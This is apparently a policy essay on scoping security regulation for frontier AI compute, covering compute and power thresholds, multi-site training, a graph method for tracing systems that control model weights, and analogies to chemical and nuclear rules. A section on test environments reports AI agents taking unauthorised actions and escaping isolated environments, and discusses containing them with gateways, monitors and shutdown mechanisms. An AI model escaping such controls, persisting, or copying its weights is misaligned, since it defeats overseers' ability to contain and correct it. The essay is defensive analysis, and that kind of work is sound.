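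BIS excluded commercial recommender systems, which choose what a shopper or social media user sees next, because it judged that they don't pose the same threat to national security. The same GPUs can rank videos and train language models, so the exclusion depends entirely on how they are used. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the customer's access must be exclusively for a qualifying recommender system and that relying on the exclusion requires a filing with BIS. Computing that ranks videos by day and trains a chatbot at night would not qualify. BIS will need a way to check, because a filing could be out of date within hours.

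The provision on existing data centres applies to those supplying a "significant volume of compute power", but it doesn't expressly define that phrase, though 12 million TPP is the obvious guess. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't define "remote access" either. It is also unclear whether an operator must add together the capacity it provides to separate restricted customers. If it must, two unrelated Chinese companies with 400 H100s each would put a site over the threshold. If not, the site could serve fifty such companies and stay under it. Aggregate TPP also doesn't measure how long a customer uses the chips. A customer with 800 H100s for one afternoon has access to more than 12 million TPP, while a customer with 700 for a year does not, though the second can do hundreds of times more computing.

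The rule's legal basis is also open to dispute. BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, since the provider ships nothing to the user, and WilmerHale reports that the bureau had supported a bill in Congress to give it that authority. BIS now maintains that a 2023 rule already prohibited some of these rentals. According to the National Law Review, the 2023 rule applies a 50 percent test, based on whether a restricted company is the main user of a data centre. A percentage share is easy to understand but would be a poor test for frontier AI, because half of a small site might be only 200 chips, while a developer could use 100,000 chips at a large campus and still be a minority customer. Comments on the new rule are open until January 19, 2027, so BIS may still change some of this.

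For a safety regulator, the rule's most important limit is that it does not affect computing rented from data centres inside the United States, because those chips have not been exported. The rule does not cover the American sites where Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX train their models.

### Measuring power

Electrical power is easier to check than computing capacity, because a grid operator knows how large a connection it has supplied and an inspector doesn't need to know which chips are in the racks. But power is a much cruder measure, as a megawatt used by AI chips looks the same on the meter as a megawatt used by email servers.

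The United Kingdom's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in Parliament in November 2025, would place cybersecurity duties on data centres as essential services. As introduced, it applies to a data centre that serves other organisations if its IT equipment can draw at least 1 megawatt (MW). The threshold is 10 MW for a data centre that a company runs only for its own needs. The threshold is lower for shared sites because a failure there hurts many customers at once, while a failure at a private site mostly hurts its owner.

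That reasoning fails for frontier AI, because theft of a model's weights can hurt people who never dealt with the company. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 1 MW supports around 780 H100s and 10 MW around 7,800, counting only the servers. (The bill's 1 MW threshold and the 12 million TPP threshold happen to equal almost the same number of H100s.) A developer could therefore keep its best model on several thousand chips in a private building and have no duties under the bill, while a landlord with a tenth of the equipment and a few dozen small tenants would be covered. It is also unclear which threshold would apply to a developer that serves paying customers from its own building, since it runs the machines for its own business but other people depend on them.

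President Trump's executive order of July 2025 on data centre permits uses a larger figure, offering faster federal permitting to projects that need more than 100 MW of new load "dedicated" to AI training, inference, simulation or synthetic data generation. In H100 servers, 100 MW can power roughly 78,000 chips, which together perform fewer than 10^20 operations per second at 16-bit precision but more than that at 8-bit.

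The word "dedicated" works tolerably well in that order because a company that wants a quick permit has every reason to show that its load really is for AI. In a safety rule, the same word would give companies a reason to show that their load isn't. The owner of a campus with 130 MW of AI machines could reserve 40 MW of them for a mixture of AI and other computing, and argue that only 90 MW was dedicated. A regulator who wanted a power threshold would do better to count all the capacity that can be used for AI, and let the operator prove that some of it can't.

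### Training across several sites

In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had connected a new data centre in Atlanta to one in Wisconsin, about 700 miles away. Both use a design Microsoft calls Fairwater, and the company intends them to work together as one very large machine for training. Google had already trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres in 2023, and OpenAI had done the same with GPT-4.5.

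The test in the 2023 order would have treated Fairwater's Atlanta and Wisconsin sites as two clusters. That wouldn't have mattered much, because Microsoft plans hundreds of thousands of chips for these sites and each could exceed 10^20 operations per second alone. The government would have received two reports and could have added them up. The 2024 proposal might have treated the two sites as one cluster, depending on whether a long-distance fibre line counts as "data center networking". The export rule's definition would easily link them if they were abroad. Both power tests apply to one site or project at a time, but sites this large would meet either threshold.

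Adding up sites therefore matters mainly for a developer that uses many medium-sized sites, and makes little difference for the giants. Four buildings with 40,000 H100s each are together well over the 10^20 threshold at either precision, but none reaches it alone, even at 8 bits. The 2023 order didn't specify whether four buildings behind one fence were a single data centre.

A network-speed condition won't reliably catch this arrangement, because sites can lower the connection speed they need by communicating less often. In the simplest form of multi-site training, each site holds a full copy of the model, learns from different data, and exchanges its proposed adjustments with the others. For a model with a trillion parameters (the individual learned numbers) at two bytes each, one set of adjustments is 2 terabytes, or 16,000 gigabits. If the sites exchange them every ten seconds, they need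 a connection of about 1,600 Gbit/s, far above any of the thresholds. In *DiLoCo* (2023), however, Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained small language models on eight separate groups of chips that communicated 500 times less than usual, with no loss of quality. With the same reduction, the sites training the trillion-parameter model would exchange adjustments every 5,000 seconds and need an average of only 3.2 Gbit/s.

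It is uncertain whether that would work for a frontier model. The DiLoCo models were tiny by current standards, and the model that the company Prime Intellect trained across three continents in 2024, using a related method, had only 10 billion parameters. Developers with a choice will probably keep preferring fast links, because they waste fewer chips, but a developer trying to stay under a threshold might accept some waste. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because much of the computing goes into having the model attempt tasks, and the machines that generate those attempts only need updated weights from time to time. They can be in another building or another country, with an ordinary connection.

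A company has designed around a network threshold before. The first US controls on AI chips, in October 2022, applied only to chips with very fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, whose slower connections allowed it to sell them to China. A year later BIS dropped the connection test and added one for "performance density". Its stated reason, quoted in the National Law Review, was to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" and combining them.

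A safety rule could therefore define linked sites by the work they do together. Machines would count as one cluster if they help train the same model, however fast or slow the link between them. This definition is narrower than the export rule's, since two sites that only share a backup service would stay separate. As with OpenAI's pause, the drawback is that the regulator would depend on company records to know which machines were doing what.

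### Splitting, idle machines and better chips

Adding up linked sites doesn't help if a customer splits its work between unrelated companies. A restricted customer could rent 750 H100s from each of ten operators whose networks aren't connected, and each operator could truthfully report that its own site was below 12 million TPP. The export rule has no obvious answer to this, because it adds up only linked data centres. European rules on chemical plants handle a milder version of the problem by adding together stocks that are each below the limit, but those stocks are all within one establishment. To catch a customer spread over ten clouds, someone has to collect reports from all ten and match the names of the customer, its subsidiaries and its intermediaries.

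Splitting a site can also be harmless. An operator might put its frontier tenant in a separate building with a separate network so that the other buildings stay out of scope. A security regulator should welcome this if the separation is real, but under a size threshold the operator benefits just as much from a division that exists only on paper.

The tests from 2023 and 2024 all counted the theoretical maximum, so an idle chip counted as much as a busy one. Colossus reportedly used less than half of its capacity in 2025, so counting the maximum more than doubles its apparent size. I think this is the right choice for most purposes, because operators can put idle machines to work in minutes, too fast for any guard force or reporting system to follow, and for loss of control the idle machines are part of the danger. But capacity is a bad guide to past use, since a year at 40 percent use looks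 the same as a year at 90 percent. The export rule is less clear about how to count a customer who has a contract for 1,000 chips and never switches on more than 500, though the words "will provide access" suggest that the contracted number counts.

As chips improve, a fixed capacity threshold covers smaller installations, and a fixed power threshold leaves more computing below it. Reaching 10^20 operations per second takes about 130 MW of H100 servers at 16 bits, but less than 15 MW of B300s at 4 bits, with about 7,400 chips in a little over 100 racks. A capacity threshold that described one of the largest clusters in the world in 2023 would now cover a fairly ordinary data hall, at least if the regulator insists on counting the fastest format. Over time, it covers more businesses that have nothing to do with the frontier. One megawatt runs about 12 million TPP of H100s, but about 27 million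 TPP of B300s, in seven racks.

A legislature can correct for this by revising the number, and the 2023 order directed the Commerce Department to update its thresholds regularly. But no realistic revision would cover every small site that holds a copy of the weights. A single rack of 72 B300s has about 20 terabytes of fast memory, and a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter takes up one terabyte, so the rack could hold and run many copies of the model. The rack has less than a third of the capacity in the export rule and uses around 140 kilowatts of power.

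## Tracing which systems hold or control frontier models

A size threshold can miss both a small site that holds a frontier model and the identity service that controls access to it. A rule can cover both if it first defines what it protects and then includes the systems that hold or control it, regardless of their size.

Model weights are the first asset that a rule about theft should protect. RAND (2024), a study based on interviews with 32 security and AI experts, notes that the weights combine the results of all the computing, data and research that went into a model, and that a thief who has them needs very little else. The thief would still need the model's architecture (the layout of its network), which they may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent for about 750 words.

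Checkpoints also belong on the list because they are portable copies of the model. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, compared widely used security standards with the needs of frontier training and found that the standards don't define weights, checkpoints or training runs as critical data. A company could therefore be certified under one of these standards without recording any of the three in its asset register.

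Once the list exists, the procedure is short:

1. List the protected assets.
2. Find every system that stores or processes one of them.
3. Add every system that could expose, alter or release an asset, or take control of a system already found.
4. Repeat step 3 with the longer list until it adds nothing new.

Systems added at step 3 that do not hold an asset are *supporting systems*. The payment card industry has long scoped its security rules much the same way.

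Steps 2 and 3 need different records. Saul (2026), who runs the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers respond to security incidents, recommends mapping an AI system's data flows from end to end, which would show where copies of an asset go. He also recommends cataloguing its "non-human identities", meaning the accounts, keys and tokens that programs use to log in to one another. The catalogue is more useful for finding supporting systems, because a program with the right key can often do as much damage as a person with the right password.

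### The procedure as a graph

In a graph where each point is a system, an arrow runs from system *u* to system *v* if someone who controlled *u* could use it to take control of *v*, or to read, alter or release an asset on *v*. A system is in scope if it holds an asset, or if a path of arrows leads from it to a system that does.

The four steps calculate this set. They start with S₀ = H. Each round forms Sₖ₊₁ by adding to Sₖ every system that has an arrow into a system in Sₖ, and the process stops when Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ. It always ends, because each round before the last adds at least one system and the number of systems is finite. A laptop could do the calculation quickly for a large cloud, but finding the arrows is hard.

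This example covers six systems in a cloud that a frontier developer shares with a retailer. Engineers use a build machine to prepare firmware (the low-level software inside the hardware), which the update server then installs.

| System | Systems it can control | When it enters scope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training cluster | Checkpoint store | Start: holds weights |
| Checkpoint store | Training cluster, which restarts from its files | Start: holds checkpoints |
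| Identity service | Training cluster, checkpoint store, update server, stock database | Round 1 |
| Update server | Training cluster, stock database | Round 1 |
| Build machine | Update server | Round 2 |
| Retailer's stock database | None | Never |

The build machine has no direct connection to the training cluster, but whoever controls it can put software on every server there through the update server. The retailer's stock database is out of scope because it controls no in-scope system, even though two in-scope systems control it. An ordinary network diagram shows connections but not their direction, so it would make the retailer look as involved as everyone else.

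Now suppose a technician once saved a password on the retailer's database server, and the password still lets anyone who has it publish updates. This adds an arrow from the database to the update server, and so a path to the weights, which brings the database into scope in round 2. The database leaves scope when the operator changes the password. Tracing therefore identifies problems to fix as well as systems to protect.

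A simple graph of this kind overstates some risks because it treats every arrow as a step an attacker could take using only one system. An encrypted backup is useless to a thief without the key, which is usually kept in a separate key management service. Some weight exports might need approval from two administrators. A more exact graph would mark the steps that need two systems at once. A rule about theft could then exclude a store of encrypted backups, as long as no path led from it to the key. A rule about sabotage would still have to cover the store, since whoever runs it can delete the backups.

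### A missing arrow: the Storm-0558 intrusion

In May and June 2023 Storm-0558, a hacking group that investigators link to the Chinese government, broke into the Microsoft cloud mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a panel of US officials and private experts, reconstructs much of what happened.

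When someone logs in to a cloud service, an identity system issues a token, a kind of digital pass, and signs it with a secret key. The mail service checks the signature before it opens the mailbox. Microsoft had one identity system for consumers and another for businesses and governments, with separate keys. Storm-0558 had obtained a consumer key from 2016 that should have worked only for consumer mail. But at customers' request, Microsoft had provided a single place to look up both systems' valid keys, without adequately updating the software that told the two kinds of key apart. Its business mail service therefore accepted tokens that the group had signed with the consumer key. This gave the group access to essentially any account in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service.

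Microsoft had designed its system so that the consumer key would not give access to government mail. An engineer tracing everything that could expose the State Department's email would therefore have had good reason to stop at the business identity system. Only a test of which keys the mail service accepted would have revealed that the consumer key worked too. An inventory of current keys might also have missed it, because Microsoft had meant to retire this key in March 2021. Microsoft had been replacing consumer keys by hand, but stopped altogether that year after the manual process contributed to a major outage.

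The path to the mailboxes must have started further back, but nobody has established where. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses and could not tell the Cyber Safety Review Board how the group got the key. It suspects a link to a 2021 intrusion in which the group used the device of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, a 5G equipment company Microsoft had bought in 2020. Microsoft believes the group had compromised the device before the purchase. Microsoft then gave the engineer credentials for its corporate network, and the group used them to get in. Microsoft has no specific evidence that the two intrusions are connected. If they are, a complete trace for the State Department's email would have had to include an engineer's device at a company Microsoft had only recently bought.

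The attackers targeted email, so the intrusion is not direct evidence of how well Microsoft or anyone else protects model weights. But clouds also use signed tokens to control access to stored files, so a similar mistake could expose a model checkpoint.

### How a whole cloud comes into scope

In any large cloud, a few services have some control over nearly every machine. They include the identity service, the management plane, the firmware update system and the key management service, which can unlock stored files. If even one frontier cluster depends on these services, all of them are in scope.

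The Foundation for American Innovation calls the management plane a "blast radius multiplier" because an intruder who takes it over can spread across the whole cluster. This is partly because servers usually contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets operators restart or reinstall the server remotely. The think tank recommends treating the management plane as "Tier-0", a label security engineers use for systems that control everything else. It also recommends treating checkpoint stores as highly privileged.

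These recommendations fit the sites that the analysis covers, which have one owner and one tenant and are used only for training. The management plane at such a site controls only frontier machines. On a shared cloud it also controls the retailer's machines, so the provider must either protect a system that serves all its customers to the standard that one of them needs, or build a separate management plane for the frontier cluster. The analysis also suggests that operators can't find all the arrows by watching traffic. Most traffic in a training cluster flows between machines inside it, at volumes that ordinary monitoring tools may be unable to handle, and the networks between accelerators have no points where anyone could inspect traffic. Tracing therefore has to rely mainly on permissions, configurations and tests.

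The retailer's own machines stay out of scope as long as the arrows only point towards them. But ordinary servers also send requests to the shared services, for example to check a login or report a fault. A flaw in how a service handles those requests can create an arrow from the server to the service.

In a hypothetical cloud of 100,000 servers, 2,000 hold a frontier model and 100 run the shared services. These 2,100 servers are in scope under the permissions the cloud's designers intended. But if any server could take over the identity service by sending it a malformed request, the other 97,900 would all have a path to the weights, and the whole cloud would be in scope. Breakouts between tenants on the same machine can have a similar effect.

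How much the boundary covers therefore depends heavily on how an operator interprets "could". Counting only intended permissions would have missed the route Storm-0558 used, but an operator can't exclude any system if every imaginable flaw counts.

The best solution is to specify the attacker. RAND divides attackers into five categories, from amateurs to the most capable states, and sets a security level for each. An operator could draw one graph per category. An amateur can use a forgotten password, but a leading intelligence agency may also know of flaws that the provider has never found. If each category can do everything the weaker ones can, the sets of arrows are nested, E₁ ⊆ E₂ ⊆ … ⊆ E₅, and so are the sets of systems in scope. At the fifth level, everything in an ordinary shared cloud may really belong in scope, and the provider would have to separate the frontier cluster before the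 procedure could exclude anyone. If a rule doesn't specify a level, the operator and the inspector are left to argue about which graph to use.

The number of steps between a system and an asset is a poor measure of danger when each step is easy. A legislator might prefer a simpler limit, such as counting only systems one arrow away from an asset. In the six-system example, that limit would leave out the build machine, although anyone who controls it can put software on every server in the cluster.

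Lighter duties for supporting systems are a better way to keep the burden down. An identity service is in scope because its administrators, signing keys and access rules could expose the weights, so the duty can apply to only those parts. A shop assistant who logs in to the stock system through the same service doesn't need a background check, because their account gives no control over anyone else's access.

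### Serving copies, older models and trade secrets

Every copy of the weights that serves customers is a protected asset. The operator has to repeat the procedure in each region, because a region may have its own storage, repair contractors and landlord even if it shares an identity service with the others.

RAND notes that commercial models have to be online nearly all the time, which limits how far operators can isolate them. But few of the people and programs that use a model need to read its weights. A serving machine can accept questions and return answers through a narrow interface that makes copying the weights difficult. If that interface works as intended, a bank whose software sends questions to the model cannot reach the weights, so its software stays out of scope. Someone could still use a large number of answers to train an imitation, but limiting how customers use the service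 is a more sensible response than bringing all their software into scope.

Age and size are weak reasons for taking a model off the list. RAND leaves out models whose weights nobody considers critical to secure, and suggests that potentially risky models could get protection by default until someone has assessed them. A regulator could make this a rule. A smaller model would stay on the list if it had dangerous capabilities, as o1-mini might have done, and an older model could come off after an assessment, even while customers were still using it. The assessment should also consider whether the older model's weights can reveal techniques that the developer still uses. Protecting particular copies from theft becomes pointless once the developer publishes the model's weights.

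Algorithmic secrets, the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train, are much harder to trace. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work on weights to cover these secrets, drawing on a workshop and follow-up discussions with 20 experts. It cites an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months, or nearly a threefold gain each year (2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8).

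The researchers say such secrets are found on developers' hard drives, in documents and chat systems, and in the minds of researchers, executives and other staff. Some are so small that one overheard phone call could reveal them. The central idea of the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, is an example. Experts at the workshop rated human routes such as casual conversation and conference talks as highly feasible for attackers at every level of capability.

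If a regulator put every such secret on the asset list, step 2 of the procedure would include most of the developer's laptops, its chat service and its document store. Step 3 would add whatever controls those, including the office network and the companies that supply the software. The boundary would then cover all the systems the developer uses for everyday work and many of its suppliers, even before any data centres were added.

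For shared infrastructure, a regulator should keep algorithmic secrets on a separate list with its own duties. The training code that reaches a provider's machines mostly runs on clusters that are already in scope because they hold weights. A duty on the developer as a company should cover the laptops and chat systems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow for this kind of division, since a company can choose a lower security level for algorithmic secrets than for weights. The two kinds of theft also have different consequences. Anyone with enough chips can run stolen weights immediately. A stolen training method takes computing, data and engineers to apply, but it can stay useful for several generations of models.

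A developer could shorten the separate list by naming only its most valuable secrets. That might not be enough, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong relationship between how valuable a secret is and how easy it is to protect. Their main remedy is to limit how many people and devices hold each secret, with stricter limits at higher security levels. At the top two levels, staff might have to work in isolated rooms and accept travel restrictions, which would probably change how a company works. Requirements like these do not fit well in a rule about data centres.

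### Test and training environments

Some systems belong within the boundary even though they contain nothing worth stealing. For example, when a developer tests whether a new model can break into computers, it sets up imitation targets and gives an AI agent (a model that can act through software tools) the means to attack them. The model itself often runs on other machines. In that case, the test environment holds no model weights, and if the operator has isolated it properly, it can't be used to reach any.

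In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task in a similar environment, the environment scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high scores more likely. Whoever controls the scoring can therefore influence what the model learns. An arrow leads from the environment to the weights, so step 3 brings the environment into scope as a system that could alter an asset, even if an outside company supplies it. A test whose scores go only to human readers has no such arrow.

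For loss of control, the arrows have to run from the agent outwards, to the systems it could reach and affect. The voluntary guidance that three US agencies published on October 16, 2026 rests on the same change of direction. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. In an ordinary cybersecurity incident, a system is the target. In a control incident, the AI system is the source. (CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. According to ExecutiveGov, a recent executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications.)

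The agencies had recent cases in mind. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar column by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 accounts of agents taking unauthorised actions in training or testing. Four frontier developers disclosed these accounts between July and October 2026, and about half involved actions that affected an outside party. The UK government's AI Security Institute also had an incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of its testing.

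SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* separates two causes among these incidents. In some, a supposedly isolated environment at an outside testing company was connected to the internet. In another, agents escaped from a developer's own environment through a previously unknown flaw. A configuration check could have found the connection but not the flaw. The cases at the outside company also show that rules covering only a developer's own sites are too narrow, because the environment that failed belonged to someone else.

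NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit vulnerabilities and misconfigurations. In the graph, this means drawing arrows for likely flaws, as one would for a capable human attacker. The agencies also recommend mapping the ways an agent could persist or communicate without permission, especially channels for copying weights or running a model unmonitored. Tracing from the weights and tracing from the agent will therefore identify some of the same systems.

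Tracing outward from an agent with internet access would take in much of the world, and no rule can put the internet in scope. The boundary has to stop at the controls that restrict the agent. The agencies recommend that operators limit network access to an approved list where possible and send any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. A rule could cover everything the agent can reach inside that gateway, plus the gateway, the monitors and the mechanism for shutting the agent down. The operator should then treat those controls as protected assets and run the original procedure on them to find every system that could switch them off.

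Some connections between systems depend on accounts rather than cables. An agent that finds a valid access token may be able to use it from another machine, so a boundary around one server won't contain it. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May similarly said that isolating a single host may not stop agents, because they can use many tools and connected services. The TechRadar column criticizes the October practices for listing four layers to monitor (the model, the software around it, the host and the network) and leaving out identity. That criticism is fair about monitoring, but the practices do cover limiting an agent's access beforehand and, according to the National Law Review's summary, revoking any credentials it obtained.

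Most test environments, such as a retailer's trial of a customer service chatbot, don't need any of this. *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance from Australia's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, focuses on tests in which a model can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, or in which the tester has weakened its safeguards. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA describing the main concern of the October practices similarly, as cutting-edge agents before release "with reduced safeguards or other high-risk, non-public systems". A binding rule could combine the two and cover any environment where a frontier model can act through tools and has not yet passed its safety tests, or is running with weakened safeguards. The Australian guidance counts monitoring and supporting infrastructure as part of the testing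 apparatus, so a rule that followed it would also cover the gateway and the shutdown mechanism.

An incident can bring more systems within the boundary. According to the National Law Review, the October practices advise operators to preserve weights, checkpoints and environments as far as an investigation requires. The evidence store may then hold a complete frontier model, so the operator has to trace every system that controls the store, as well as the investigators' machines if they receive a copy.

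## How chemical, nuclear and biological rules treat mixed-use sites

Chemical works, nuclear plants and university laboratories also keep dangerous material beside ordinary business. Their regulators have had decades to decide how much of a site to cover, and have reached quite different answers. European Union rules cover a whole chemical works, while US rules cover the connected equipment inside one. Nuclear inspectors use a narrow boundary for counting material and a wider one for looking around the site. US rules on dangerous pathogens can cover only two rooms in a university building.

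### Seveso III: the whole establishment

*Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), the current version of the Seveso Directive, is the EU's main law on industrial accidents. It applies to an "establishment", meaning the whole location under an operator's control where dangerous substances are present, including "common or related infrastructures or activities". If a plant is covered, so are its warehouses, railway sidings and docks, even the parts that hold nothing dangerous.

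An annex to the European Union directive sets two thresholds, in tonnes, for most substances or types of hazard. The lower one brings basic duties, and the upper one adds others, such as a detailed safety report. An operator that holds several substances, each below its threshold, has to divide each quantity by its threshold and add up the results:

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + … ≥ 1

If the total is 1 or more, the directive applies. The Seveso Expert Group's *Directive 2012/18/EU (Seveso-III-Directive) Questions & Answers* (2018), advice from national and EU officials that has no legal force, takes a company with 4 tonnes each of ethylene oxide and propylene oxide. Both have a lower threshold of 5 tonnes and an upper one of 50:

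- lower tier: 4/5 + 4/5 = 1.6, so the basic duties apply
- upper tier: 4/50 + 4/50 = 0.16, so the additional duties do not

The operator does this sum separately for health, physical and environmental hazards and does not combine the totals. Suppose a site holds 6 tonnes of chlorine (threshold 10), 15 tonnes of other toxic chemicals (threshold 50) and 30 tonnes of chemicals that poison aquatic life (threshold 100). Chlorine counts under both health and environment. The health total is 6/10 + 15/50 = 0.9 and the environmental total is 6/10 + 30/100 = 0.9. Both are below 1, so the site stays outside the directive, whereas a single sum for all the chemicals would be 1.2 and bring it within the directive.

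The relevant quantity is the largest present, or likely to be present, at any one time. The Expert Group advises that even a brief excess counts, and that a warehouse operator holding 20 tonnes of a highly toxic substance can't exclude 16 of them just because they are in transit.

Under the 2% rule, an operator can ignore a quantity of up to 2% of the threshold if its location means it could not set off a major accident elsewhere in the establishment. For ethylene oxide, 2% of the lower threshold is 100 kilograms, so a company could ignore 80 kilograms in an isolated laboratory but would have to count it if it were next to the chlorine tank.

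According to the Expert Group, the rule applies to each location separately, even when the company has far more of the same substance elsewhere. Taken literally, that would let an operator split 6 tonnes among sixty isolated stores and count none of it. But the exemption only affects whether an establishment is in scope. If it is, the safety report must still mention the small stocks and explain why they are not a major hazard.

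The directive covered 11,059 establishments in 2022, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025). Member states reported 62 major accidents at them from 2019 to 2022, or about 15 a year. The Commission's own figure of 22 a year seems to include near misses. The Commission regards these numbers as evidence that the directive helps keep accidents rare. But they provide very little evidence about whether the boundary is in the right place, because the directive defines a major accident as one at an establishment it covers, so the figures would leave out a disaster at a warehouse just below the thresholds.

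### The fire next door

On September 26, 2019, a fire in Rouen, in northern France, spread across the boundary between a lubricant additives plant owned by the American company Lubrizol and a warehouse run by NL Logistique. Lubrizol's plant had been in the upper tier since 2009 because of the summing rule. The warehouse was not a Seveso establishment, although Lubrizol's products could take up about half of its used space.

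Soulié and Bulant (2020) reported in *Incendie de l'usine Lubrizol* that 4,252 of the 9,505 tonnes that burned were on the warehouse side, and that 1,600 of those 4,252 tonnes belonged to Lubrizol. The official inquiry, Vie publique's *L'incendie « Lubrizol / NL Logistique » du 26 septembre 2019 à Rouen*, could not establish which side the fire started on.

Inspectors had visited Lubrizol more than thirty times between 2013 and 2019, but they treated the warehouse under a lighter permit category than its size required, because its owner had never told them it had moved up. The warehouse had no sprinklers, and nobody was there at night. A hearing at the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house, discussed inspections of the warehouse in 2013 and 2017, both made because Lubrizol wanted more storage space. The inspectorate therefore knew the two businesses were connected, but the regulatory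 boundary still followed the property line.

The Seveso directive defines a "neighbouring establishment" as one close enough to another to make an accident more likely or more serious. But an establishment has to meet the directive's thresholds itself, so the definition doesn't cover a site next door that falls below them. The inquiry recommended inspecting Seveso sites together with the sites around them, and checking whether fire could spread between them.

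Lubrizol was already in the upper tier, so storing drums next door didn't change its status, and none of this shows that it moved stock to avoid regulation. Clear cases of operators splitting stock to stay below a Seveso threshold are hard to find. Apart from the 2% rule, splitting stock within one site gains an operator little, because the total covers the whole site. But two unrelated companies on adjoining land each count only their own stock, and the same weakness would arise on a cloud campus with a separate landlord, cloud provider and developer.

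### US process safety: the connected equipment

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety in the United States, draws a smaller boundary. Its process safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, applies to a "process" that involves at least a threshold quantity of a highly hazardous chemical. OSHA (2007) counts interconnected vessels as a single process, and does the same for separate vessels located so that the chemical "could be involved in a potential release". The Environmental Protection Agency uses almost the same words in its accident rules, according to its *What is the definition of "process"?*.

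The threshold for flammable gases is 10,000 pounds, or about 4.5 tonnes. If a pipe joins two vessels that each hold 6,000 pounds, they count as one process with 12,000 pounds, and the rule applies. If the company removes the pipe and moves one vessel to the far end of the site, they become two processes of 6,000 pounds each, and the rule applies to neither. If it removes the pipe but leaves the vessels side by side, they still count as one process, because a fire at one could burst the other. The offices and the unconnected workshop are out of scope in all three cases.

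Companies have often asked OSHA where a process ends. OSHA (1994) told a chemical company that a storage tank with a fixed pipe to a covered process was part of that process. Another company asked about a plastics plant with two parts, only the first of which contained hazardous chemicals. A conveyor that could carry only plastic pellets joined them, and the company's hazard analysis had found that an accident in the first part could not affect the second. OSHA (1995) replied that the two parts were still a single process because the conveyor connected them. This approach is easy to enforce, but it covers equipment that poses no danger. A cloud regulator who followed it would cover every retailer whose servers send log-in requests to a shared identity service.

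Heinz argued that the steps in making its vinegar were separate processes. OSHA (1996) rejected this argument, in a letter it has since archived, because pipes connected the ethanol tanks to the blending vessels. In another dispute, the government argued before OSHRC, the commission that hears employers' challenges to OSHA, that such pipes cancelled an exemption for flammable liquids in ordinary unpressurised tanks. The judge ruled against the government, and OSHA stopped counting those tanks even where a pipe connects them to a covered process. An exemption written with a simpler site in mind can therefore leave a large gap in a carefully drawn boundary.

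OSHA has dealt more firmly with split ownership. For flammable materials, its rule requires the threshold quantity to be "on site in one location". After a case before the commission over what those words meant, OSHA interpreted them as an area under the control of an employer "or group of affiliated employers", according to Occupational Health & Safety's *OSHA Defines 'On Site in One Location' for Process Safety Management* (2007). A company therefore can't escape the rule by giving each tank to a different subsidiary. But this interpretation would not treat Lubrizol and its warehouse as one location, because the two companies were independent.

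### Nuclear safeguards: one boundary for material, another for the site

Nuclear safeguards are the checks by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. The agency's standard agreement, INFCIRC/153, divides plants into *material balance areas*. The operator must be able to measure everything that enters or leaves such an area, and to measure the stock inside when necessary. The accounts then work like those of a shop:

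missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If an area starts with 500 kilograms, receives 100, ships 90 and has 508 at the next count, 2 kilograms are missing. The cause may be theft, measurement error or material stuck in the pipes. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb.

Measurement errors at a large plant can easily exceed that. In 2003 Japan disclosed that the accounts of its Tokai reprocessing plant were 206 kilograms of plutonium short after about 25 years of operation. A recalculation later that year reduced the figure to 59 kilograms. Nobody has shown that any plutonium left the plant. Even a heavy, radioactive metal is hard to account for if measurements at the boundary are poor.

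Two provisions of INFCIRC/153 are useful for shared sites. A country can ask for a special material balance area around a step that involves commercial secrets, so that inspectors measure what goes in and comes out without watching what happens inside. A country can also have small quantities exempted, but the limits are national totals (one kilogram for plutonium and enriched uranium, with some adjustments for enrichment), so spreading the material over ten laboratories doesn't raise them.

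Material balance areas only work for material the country has declared. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq carried out secret nuclear work at Tuwaitha, the complex where inspectors regularly checked its declared material. They had no routine right to look in the other buildings. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a model for additional agreements, INFCIRC/540, which adds a wider boundary called the *site*.

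Under Article 18, a site is the area that the country marks out around a nuclear facility. It must also include co-located installations that provide or use essential services, such as waste stores and "hot cells" (shielded rooms where staff handle radioactive objects), even if the cells contain no nuclear material. The country must supply a map and describe what each building is for. Inspectors can ask to see any place on the site with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already there for an inspection.

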